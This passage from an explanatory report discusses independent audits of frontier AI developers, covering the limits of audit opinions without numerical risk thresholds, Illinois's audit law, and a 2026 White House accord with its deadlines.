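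The auditor can give the third opinion only if somebody has set a limit, for example a 0.1% yearly chance of a serious incident. If 50 criminal groups a year try to get past the filters, 1% of them succeed, and 1% of those cause a serious incident, the yearly chance is about 0.5%. That is five times the limit, even though the company followed its procedure and made a true claim about its filters. Without the limit, the auditor could report the 0.5% but couldn't say whether the company had passed.

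### The audits in Illinois and under the White House accord

Illinois passed the first US state law to require independent audits of large frontier AI developers. According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the audits will be annual and start in 2028. An auditor who compares a company's conduct with its published framework can give the first opinion and, with enough access to test results, the second. The third would require the state or the company to set a limit. If frameworks still lack numerical limits in 2028, as all 12 did in SaferAI's evaluation, a clean audit against one won't show that the company's risk is below any particular level.

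The other new audits are voluntary. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed an accord with the White House. Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks* (2026) reported that the accord calls on companies to set up their own safety controls and submit them to internal and independent external review. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said boards of directors would also review the auditors' reports, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026).

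The accord had no dates until December, when the companies agreed to a timetable. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists these deadlines:

| Due by the end of | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | An in-house team that watches over the safety of its models, a contract with an outside auditor, and a public plan with dates for its technical safeguards |
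| January 2027 | Minimum company standards for those safeguards and, as a goal, a first compliance review by independent directors |

The auditors have no deadline to finish. The companies have to hire them a month before the minimum standards are due, so some auditors may start work before they know what they are auditing against. This could help if the companies let them comment on drafts, but an auditor who helps write a standard is less independent when judging whether it is adequate.

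Even so, the promise goes well beyond what most of the six companies had included in their frameworks. On SaferAI's criterion for using external auditors, Anthropic scored 75% and OpenAI 50%, but Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI scored 10% each and Nvidia 0%.

Because each company sets its own controls, an auditor could easily find just that a company meets standards it wrote for itself. That finding is still useful. Anthropic discovered that its biological weapons filters had not been running on contractors' conversations for almost a year, and an auditor checking whether the filters covered all the intended traffic might have noticed much sooner, without estimating any probability. But people who hear that a company "passed its safety audit" will probably assume that someone found its models safe. Auditors could prevent some of this confusion by stating at the top of each report which of the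 three opinions they are giving.

The companies could also put a numerical limit into their January standards, such as SaferAI's example of a 1% yearly chance of more than $500 million in damage. If the evidence supports only a range that includes the limit, such as 0.2% to 5%, the auditor should decline to say whether the risk is above or below the limit and list the measurements that would narrow the range.
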